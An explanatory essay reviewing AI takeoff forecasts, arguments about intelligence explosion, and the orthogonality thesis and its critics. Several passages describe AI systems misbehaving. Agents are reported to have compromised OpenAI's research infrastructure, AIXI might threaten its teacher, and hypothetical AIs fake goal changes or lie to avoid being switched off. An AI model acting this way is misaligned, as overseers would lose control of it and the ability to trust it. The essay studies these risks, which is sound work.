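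The public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is weaker than that figure suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take a large part of the conclusion on trust.

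Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that r is above 1. Suppose people did all of a company's research until agents took over half of it and did that half almost instantly. Research would go about twice as fast even if r were 0.5, but that gain would come only once. To find out whether progress sustains itself, researchers would have to separate the effect of handing more work to AI from the effect of each AI improving the next, and no published measurement does this.

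### Forecasts and how they have changed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The group later moved its forecasts further out, then closer again. It tracks a milestone called the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, his median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Eli Lifland's median at that time was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive after October 2070. The two colleagues disagreed this widely even though they shared a model and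 most of their evidence.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

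The biggest reason for the change was METR's report, which they take to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched this speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, which extrapolate trends such as the level of automation in Anthropic's research or the speed-up that employees report, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods extrapolate from data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

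In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Such a surprising result suggests that the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the model was wrong. He found METR's result consistent with what the companies had been saying for months, and thinks the people it surprised had made a mistake earlier.

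Some other inputs are also unreliable. The group relies partly on Anthropic employees' estimates of how much faster AI makes them, which averaged fourfold for coding in an April 2026 survey. METR's study of programmers found a speed-up of only 4–20%, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

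The forecasts are also very sensitive to single results. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal estimate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that improvements in research taste alone would sustain an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%. Such large shifts are reasonable in a model with a threshold, but anyone using these dates should expect them to move again.

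### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary prediction, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers has given strong enough evidence for it. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density doubling at its regular pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

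Those figures support the premise but not the conclusion. Ideas became much harder to find, but they remained valuable enough to more than make up for it. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of density, which would be an r of about 5 in the growth model.

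Thorstad's better argument is that twenty doublings of chip density might add up to only a modest increase in intelligence. Chess programs have tended to gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubled, so exponential growth in hardware produced only steady growth in skill.

The growth model partly avoids this problem because A measures research, not intelligence. If a company makes its software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher on the same chips, even if no copy is any smarter. But twice as many researchers won't do twice as much research if they are all waiting for the same experiments to finish.

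Thorstad was right that the case rested on thin evidence when he wrote. There is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but the value of r after full automation is still mostly guesswork.

### Experiments and chips

AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models, which takes time and many chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and says that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's figures gives the example of a researcher whose work is half coding. If the other half cannot go any faster, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output.

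The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If TasteVal's result carries over to real research, a model like Opus 5.5 would reach the same result in less than half the time on the same hardware. That would partly get around the bottleneck, but even researchers who choose experiments perfectly still have to run them, and the next model has to be trained before anyone can use what the research discovered. When the AI Futures Project added this training delay to its takeoff model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

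*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some support to both sides. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This supports the case for an explosion, since a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips can only work through better algorithms. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers may have found those algorithms only because they had so many chips to experiment on.

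METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz, found none that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think faster research would transform the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. The later stages are slow because companies have to reorganise, workers have to learn, and in areas such as medicine a mistake can kill someone. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar from AI.

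They also doubt that AI can go far beyond human performance in many fields. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and they think skilled people are already close to that limit. They think AI can far surpass people in only a few kinds of thinking, such as chess. Mathematics now looks like another, and it is much more useful than chess.

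In a joint essay with several *AI 2027* authors in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such an AGI is coming soon. Both expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon, so the high scores of 2026 are consistent with both views.

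The account of slow adoption is more convincing for hospitals than for AI companies. Inside OpenAI, agents' running time rose in a few months from less than human researchers' working time to three times as much. An AI company needs nobody's permission to change how its own researchers work, and those researchers are unusually good at using the tools. So the feedback loop could run quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Everyone else would then have less time to prepare, and the resulting system might also have little influence outside the company that built it.

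### Why intelligence is not power

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022) that an AI smarter than any one person need not be more powerful than humanity. Humans came to dominate other animals by working in groups that trade, share knowledge and build machines, not because each human is clever enough to do it alone. A person alone in a forest, without tools or anything learned from other people, is not very powerful.

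Grace is right that "smarter than a person" does not imply "able to defeat people". But AI systems can also work in groups and use tools, as people do. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, and each copy has learned from a large part of what people have written down. AI systems mostly lack control over resources. They own no property, and they run on computers that people can switch off.

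Intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and power is the ability to reach it even when others resist. Intelligence leads to power only if a system has some means of acting, such as money, access to other computers or people who will do what it asks. The problem must also be one where better thinking helps. Better thinking helps with breaking into a computer network, but no system, however intelligent, could predict the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny unmeasured differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly.

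The system would also have to stay ahead of its opponents, including companies and governments with powerful AI of their own. If r is well above 1, one company's system could pull far ahead of all the others within months. If r is below 1, competitors and defenders would probably have years to catch up. Even a system with every advantage would use its power against people only if its goals gave it a reason to.

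Automating AI research meets the first of these conditions almost by default, because agents need access to code, chips and training systems to do the work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. OpenAI was still able to shut the service down, but its use of computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while its teams adapted. The more of its research a company hands to agents, the more switching them off will disrupt that research.

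## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal. He also described the two more strongly, as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal affects its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

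Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found more exceptions, and in *General Purpose Intelligence* he calls the thesis literally false. An agent that wants to be less efficient is unlikely to have become intelligent. An agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult, could not function. Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex and is not about the agent's own intelligence. The claim needs no separate defence for less intelligent agents, because a highly intelligent agent can always be made less intelligent.

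Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article that Yudkowsky edited, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for every feasible goal, there could be an agent that pursues it. This excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special defect or complication to keep that goal. The argument for catastrophe needs something close to the strong form, because a paperclip maximiser that had to cripple its own thinking to remain one would not be much of a threat.

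### A planner takes its goal as an input

The simplest argument for the thesis comes from the way a planning program works. The program needs a list of plans, a forecast of what each plan would lead to, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. It calculates the expected utility of each plan and carries out the one with the highest:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o

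- a is a plan.
- P(o | a) is the probability that plan a leads to outcome o.
- U(o) is the utility of outcome o.

Suppose the program runs a workshop that has a tonne of steel and can make paperclips or hospital bed frames.

| Plan | Forecast | Expected paperclips | Expected bed frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only paperclips | 70% chance of 1,000,000 paperclips, 30% chance that the machine jams after 400,000 | 820,000 | 0 |
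| Make only bed frames | 90% chance of 100 frames, 10% chance of 20 | 0 | 92 |
| Make some of each | 500,000 paperclips and 50 frames for certain | 500,000 | 50 |

The program makes only paperclips if utility is the number of paperclips, and only bed frames if utility is the number of bed frames. Utility could also count both, with one frame worth 10,000 paperclips. The three plans then score 820,000, 920,000 and 1,000,000, and the program chooses the highest-scoring one, which makes some of each. The search and the forecasts are the same in every case. A better forecast of how often the machine jams could help the program achieve any of these goals.

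Arbital makes a similar point with an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip. Anyone who accepted would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. How many a plan will produce is a question of fact, and the answer is the same whether they want the money or the paperclips.

Critics object that the example assumes what it is supposed to show. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that classical decision theory starts by separating knowledge from values, whereas what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. Artificial planners also have to be selective, because no system can forecast everything. The workshop program, for example, would study wire-bending under one goal and hospital orders under another. Arbital replies that an agent can have good reason to learn things it has no interest in for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser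 that expects physics to be useful later has a reason to study it now.

That is a good reply on whether such agents can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could swap a neural network's goals so easily. Armstrong agrees that the thesis is trivially true of an agent with a utility function written into its program, but he sets such agents aside because neural networks, evolved programs and people have no such function.

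### AIXI

The workshop program is not intelligent, and a critic could accept everything about it while denying that a superintelligence could have the same structure. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does have that structure. It would get the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that he and Legg proposed. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice of action in one line, which looks like this in slightly shortened form:

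aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

- aₖ is the action AIXI takes now, at step k. Its life ends at step m.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward it will receive from now on.
- q is a program that might be generating everything AIXI observes. AIXI discards any program that conflicts with what it has seen so far.
- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.
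- The alternating "max" and Σ mean that AIXI plans to take the best action at every future step, and averages over what it might observe in between.

Suppose only two programs still fit the evidence, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI treats the shorter one as four times as likely, which gives it a probability of 80%. If an action earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, its expected reward is 0.8.

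AIXI's formula doesn't specify what earns a reward. The environment supplies the reward with each observation, for example +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing. If the signs were reversed, AIXI would learn to lose using the same formula. Hutter also describes a scaled-down version that runs on a real computer and learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules.

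No computer can run AIXI itself. Simple approximations improve with more computing power, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the power they need grows very rapidly for each steady gain in intelligence. AIXI is also not quite neutral between goals, because it gives complicated reward functions less weight at the start. It would therefore tend to need more evidence to work out that its environment rewarded something complicated.

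AIXI is the best possible agent only on average. It gets the highest average reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, but other agents beat it in particular environments. Hutter also cited its Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every possible way of behaving is Pareto optimal across these environments, so this doesn't set AIXI apart. AIXI's superiority therefore depends on how the environments are weighted. This weakens AIXI as a standard of intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence leads to good goals.

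A more serious difficulty for the orthogonality thesis is that, strictly speaking, every AIXI has the same final goal, which is to maximize its reward. If its designers reward it for making paperclips, it makes them only to get the reward. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening its teacher among the things it might do to get more. Arbital accepts this limitation and adds that it would be hard to rework the design so that its final goal was to make huge diamonds.

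Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, removed part of this limitation. They replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and proved that an optimal way of behaving exists for any such function that is continuous. These agents can have different final goals, but the goals still concern what the agent does and observes. It therefore remains hard to specify an agent that wants diamonds to exist whether or not it ever sees them.

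### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong begins by observing informally that scientists have been humanitarian (Darwin), vindictive (Newton) and murderous (Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber). These few chosen examples are weak evidence, and the gap in intelligence between any two scientists is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence. His main argument moves from agents that could exist in theory to human-level AI, and then to superhuman AI.

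He starts with AIXI and tries to get from there to something physically possible. He imagines an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources and some goal G, whose task is to design an AI that could run in the real world and pursue G. It would find the best possible design, and that design would be the intelligent agent the thesis requires. The argument fails if no efficient agent with goal G is possible, because then even a designer with unlimited resources couldn't find one.

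Armstrong answers by setting out what anyone who denies the thesis has to accept. For at least one goal G:

- no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent that pursues G;
- a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources;
- a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so.

Armstrong acknowledges that these all follow from the single claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, so they are not independent reasons to reject that claim. The last item is the most persuasive, because people can organise themselves to do almost anything for money or under threat. A critic could still reply that these people would be pursuing G for some further reason, and that nobody clever would want G for its own sake.

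Armstrong next argues that if any person has ever had a certain goal, people who could build human-level AI could build one with that goal, in the extreme case by copying that person's brain. To extend the argument beyond human final goals, he points to the much wider range of things people do as a means to something else. A person threatened with a gun will file papers or put sharks into tanks, and is no less intelligent for doing so. Armstrong imagines a single program that plays both the person making the threat and the person threatened. A simple part checks progress towards the goal G, and it erases a second, intelligent part, whose goal is to survive, if progress stops.

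The intelligent part, however, has a reason to disable the checker. Armstrong expects the intelligent part to adopt the goal as its own if it is anything like a human, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. That might happen in a human-like mind, but the arrangement looks less stable the more intelligent the threatened part is.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the superhuman level, because whatever process leads to superintelligence might leave some goals out of reach. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under "convergence", every human-designed superintelligence ends up with one of a small set of goals. Under "incompleteness", large categories of goals are unreachable, but many others remain.

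Armstrong argues against convergence by pointing out that designers who want an AI to pursue a goal G will do their best to keep its goals from drifting. For convergence to hold, they would have to fail every time, even if they foresaw it. If designers do fail to instil the goals they want, their mistakes might just as easily widen the range of goals as narrow it. Armstrong concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

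He also asks readers to imagine an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Anyone could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. To deny this, a critic has to hold that nobody could build an Oracle. This is probably Armstrong's best argument, and it works like the workshop planner example but with superhuman forecasts. It depends on the human-level AI asking about the right actions, and on the Oracle having no goals of its own that would lead it to bias its answers.

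Armstrong thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely for AI systems that people could build, but don't prove it. The paper meets the standard for success he set in an earlier forum draft, *General purpose intelligence*, which was to force people to argue for their view that a smart AI will discover the right morality, instead of assuming it.

### Hume on reason and desire

Some arguments for orthogonality seem to prove too much. If the space of possible minds is so vast that some must want paperclips, then some must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that the size of the space doesn't distinguish the two cases. But an agent that gets arithmetic wrong will plan badly, whereas wanting paperclips doesn't make its predictions less accurate. A critic might answer that wanting paperclips above everything else is also a mistake, one that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice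 and correct.

In the 1730s, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason to doubt this. He argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the arithmetic would not move him if he cared about neither. People can learn what causes what by reasoning, but they act on the answer only if they already care about the cause or the effect.

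Hume thought that learning the truth can change what people want. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it if they learn that it isn't. A desire can be mistaken if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. But without either mistake, even a terrible desire is not contrary to reason. Hume's example is someone who would "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

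According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, although *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* questions whether Hume belongs in the modern debate about this theory. If the theory is right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth and have no motivation to act on any of them. But many philosophers reject the theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate without a desire.

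One possibility is that an agent's other desires are stronger than its motivation to do what it believes it ought to do. An AI might believe that it ought to stop making paperclips and feel some pull to stop, but carry on because its desire for paperclips is stronger. The orthogonality thesis would then still hold, although greater understanding could influence what an agent does.

Another argument is that an agent could be extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate action. For example, it might be superb at engineering and strategy but have no moral beliefs. Applying this argument to a system trained on a large part of human writing requires distinguishing the ability to predict what people will say about right and wrong from believing any of it.

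Finally, people might be able to build a system so alien that it has no real equivalent of beliefs and desires. Hume's theory and its rivals are about how beliefs and desires interact, so none of them would apply. The system could still search very effectively for ways to bring about some result. Bostrom doesn't argue that anyone could build such a system, only that the thesis would hold if people could build one for any goal.

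### The man who doesn't mind future Tuesdays

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean a practical skill, and some philosophers expect more than that of a rational agent. He illustrates the difference with a case from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes.

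Parfit thinks this man is irrational. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the man's attitude to the ordinary habit of postponing an ordeal while knowing that the delay will make it worse. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on whether Parfit is right, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skills such as prediction and planning. The man could be excellent at forecasting, comparing surgeons and booking his operations for Tuesdays.

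The case is an imperfect illustration, because the man's preferences seem to change at midnight. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about the philosopher Sharon Street's defence of such a man, describes how his earlier self has to plot to make sure that his Tuesday self goes through with the operation. An agent that keeps undoing its own plans is not very good at planning. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't have this problem, since its goal could stay the same from day to day.

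Someone could object that a system with such pointless goals shouldn't be called intelligent. Arbital answers that changing the definition doesn't change what the system can do. If a paperclip maximiser can invent new technology and outmanoeuvre people, it is just as dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent. The substantive objection is that these abilities would lead an agent to revise its goals. Whether they would depends on what happens when a capable agent reflects on its goals.

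### What the thesis leaves open

None of these arguments involves a probability. The workshop program runs equally well with any of its utility functions, and you can't tell from the program which one its owner will install. Armstrong expects the first advanced AI systems to come from particular teams, whose methods will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to those teams that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

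*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that real training, competition and self-modification would be unlikely to produce one. It predicts that the systems that win out will value intelligence itself, though not that they will be kind.

The thesis is also vague about how much a strange goal might reduce an agent's ability. In the discussion below the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggests counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think at least 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that 99% confidence in the thesis would be far too high even if the required efficiency were only 50%, though he would then call it "very likely". A small handicap could matter a good deal if AI systems with different goals were competing.

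Christiano also thinks that most of the plausible ways the thesis could be false would be bad news. According to Arbital, he takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI systems could keep only some kinds of goals as they retrain themselves, perhaps only goals about their own sensory data, because other kinds are too hard to supervise. A stable AI that cared about human welfare might then be impossible, whereas the strong form of the thesis implies that such an AI could be as capable as any other.

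## Whether a very intelligent system would correct its own goals

People often respond to the paperclip maximiser by saying that anything so intelligent would realise that paperclips don't matter. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who reduced the standard argument to two premises, developed this response into an objection.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control is about general intelligence, the broad understanding that people have, only much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. (Money is in banks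 and banks are beside rivers, but it doesn't follow that money is beside rivers.)

Supporters of the argument would have to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout to repair it. Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis becomes hard to believe if both premises are about general intelligence. People sometimes think about their goals, decide that some are bad and act differently. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as pointless. An intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

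If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon don't see where the danger comes from. A chess program plays better than any person but has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to work out that more electricity or a weaker opponent would help it win, which requires reasoning about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must repeatedly decide what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous AI would need the general's kind of intelligence. If it can recognize that electricity would help it win at chess, they see no reason why it couldn't also question whether chess is worth playing.

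This argument treats revising instrumental goals and revising final goals as the same ability. The general who gives up a battle drops an instrumental goal because it no longer helps her win the war, but the example doesn't show her questioning the war itself. Similarly, an AI that looks beyond the chessboard for ways to win is still trying to win. An AI could therefore have instrumental intelligence broad enough to be dangerous without ever revising its final goal.

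### What a Go program could think

Müller and Cannon illustrate their objection with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They list 14 thoughts and say that, on the standard account, the program could have only the first four. These are that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too. The other ten include the thoughts that winning by better play is more honourable than bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this division arbitrary.

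It would be arbitrary for the orthogonality thesis to require that a superintelligence be unable to consider some thoughts that people can. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought a person can, but wouldn't necessarily conclude that the thought is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, if "negative utility" means losing games of Go, a Go program would be right to reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, provided that killing them didn't affect how many games it won.

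That reply defines its terms by the program's own goal. Häggström therefore also considers a definition of utility that is independent of that goal: the world's total pleasure minus its total suffering. The program could easily work out that killing everyone would lower this utility, but that would give it no reason to avoid doing so, because its goal is to win at Go.

Several thoughts on the list combine something the program could find out with something it would have to care about.

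| Thought | What the program could find out | What it might not care about |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing a human hurts them, so it should avoid doing so | Stabbing causes pain | Whether anyone is in pain |
| World domination may violate people's rights | Which rights people claim and how they would suffer | Whether people have those rights or suffer |
| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it | Breaking promises loses it trust | Promises it could break without anyone noticing |
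| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Conflicting goals waste effort | Nothing, since this also helps it win |

One reader of the paper replied with a thought experiment. A woman has excellent evidence that she is in a simulation, that the people around her are characters who aren't conscious, and that all real humans, including her children, will be tortured unless white wins a certain game of Go. She would gladly bribe or kill a character to make white win, without worrying whether that was honourable. This shows that a highly intelligent mind can devote all its reasoning to a game of Go, but since she is doing it for her children, it doesn't show that such a mind could want to win for no further reason.

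### The standard for judging a goal

Thinking about a goal gives an agent a reason to change it only if the agent has some standard by which another goal is better. Müller and Cannon consider several ways an AI might fail to correct itself. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, never do so, reflect without changing anything, or change its goals without acting on the new ones. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect, but he is unsure how often it would and thinks this may depend on its design. He dismisses the idea that it would adopt new goals without acting on them, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He argues instead that reflection would rarely lead it to change its final goal.

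Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers changing its goal to preserving ecosystems. It expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its present goal and a thousand if it switches. It still has the present goal when it decides, so it compares the options by the number of paperclips and keeps that goal. Being more intelligent would only make it better at this comparison.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't look beyond its narrow view and compare the goals by some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier occupation. He later admitted that this is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the critics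 dispute. Still, an AI can only compare goals by their worthiness if it already cares about worthiness, and the critics need to explain where that concern came from.

People are the obvious counterexample, because they sometimes change their deepest aims. Häggström thinks they do this because they are confused about what their final goals are, and so try out different ones. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Neither explanation is fully convincing, because hunger strikers override the drive for food for a cause, and they don't seem confused about what they want.

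Another explanation is that people have many desires and weigh some against others. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to see more of their children is putting one desire ahead of another, not following a standard outside all their desires. An AI with several conflicting goals might change in the same way, so Häggström's argument is most convincing for an agent with one clear goal. But an AI with conflicting goals would become kinder only if it already had some concern for others. Careful thought can remove contradictions from a set of values, but people whose values are consistent will still disagree if they start from different ones, as a nationalist and a defender of all humanity do.

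Müller and Cannon's objection therefore doesn't defeat the possibility claim, but it does show that their two premises are not enough without an argument that a generally intelligent AI would have a dangerous goal and keep it. They accept that they may have missed a sound argument. They also think that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

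### When changing a goal serves the old one

An agent can sometimes achieve more of its goal by giving that goal up. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's source code orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will create and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

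*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes more ordinary reasons to do this. In one example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she cooperates. Suppose her cooperation would gain it 100 paperclips and the reward would use up 20. Once Alice has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. She foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. But if it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking the promise would be worse for it than losing 20 paperclips, Alice can trust it and cooperate. The AI then ends up with 80 paperclips, so the change serves its original goal.

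Such an AI might not become honest. Miller and colleagues imagine one defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong. An attacker will then take silence to mean the castle is weak, so the AI will lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows it can lie, nobody will believe what it says, and it will lose some crops but keep the castle, which may be better.

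Most of these changes make sense only if the AI expects them to advance its old goal, the AI cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function. The last condition matters for the claim about opacity because, if nobody can check an AI's goals, pretending to change them works as well as changing them and requires the AI to give up less. Miller and colleagues agree that the AI would prefer to pretend if it could. Other agents would then look for evidence that is hard to fake, which could give the AI a reason to make its own code easier to understand.

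How much an AI's goals would change depends on its surroundings. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals, so the orthogonality thesis would apply in full. One with a few powerful rivals would probably adjust its goals somewhat. If many AIs were competing so fiercely that any slight disadvantage was fatal, each would have to replace nearly all of its original goal with whatever best influenced the others, and they might all end up wanting nearly the same thing. This defeats the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, almost any such combination could still exist in some environment, which is all the possibility claim requires.

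This offers people only limited reassurance. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence that changes itself to value its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off. Because it really does value their wishes, it doesn't want to turn on them when it later becomes superhuman. This works only if the AI still needs people's trust when it makes the change and people can verify the change. An AI that needed only other AIs would not have this reason to value human welfare.

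A series of goal changes can also turn an AI against what it first valued, even if each change looks like an improvement at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and change their goals to value both products equally. A third AI, which wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their new values the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have avoided this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal, but its partners might then have trusted it less. An AI that started out caring about people could lose that concern in the same way.

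### If there are moral facts

So far, the AI has judged only by its own goals. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone wants or thinks. If they are right, the AI might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong and stop for that reason. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines this as one of several possible weaknesses in the standard theory of AI goals and finds the criticisms "far from conclusive".

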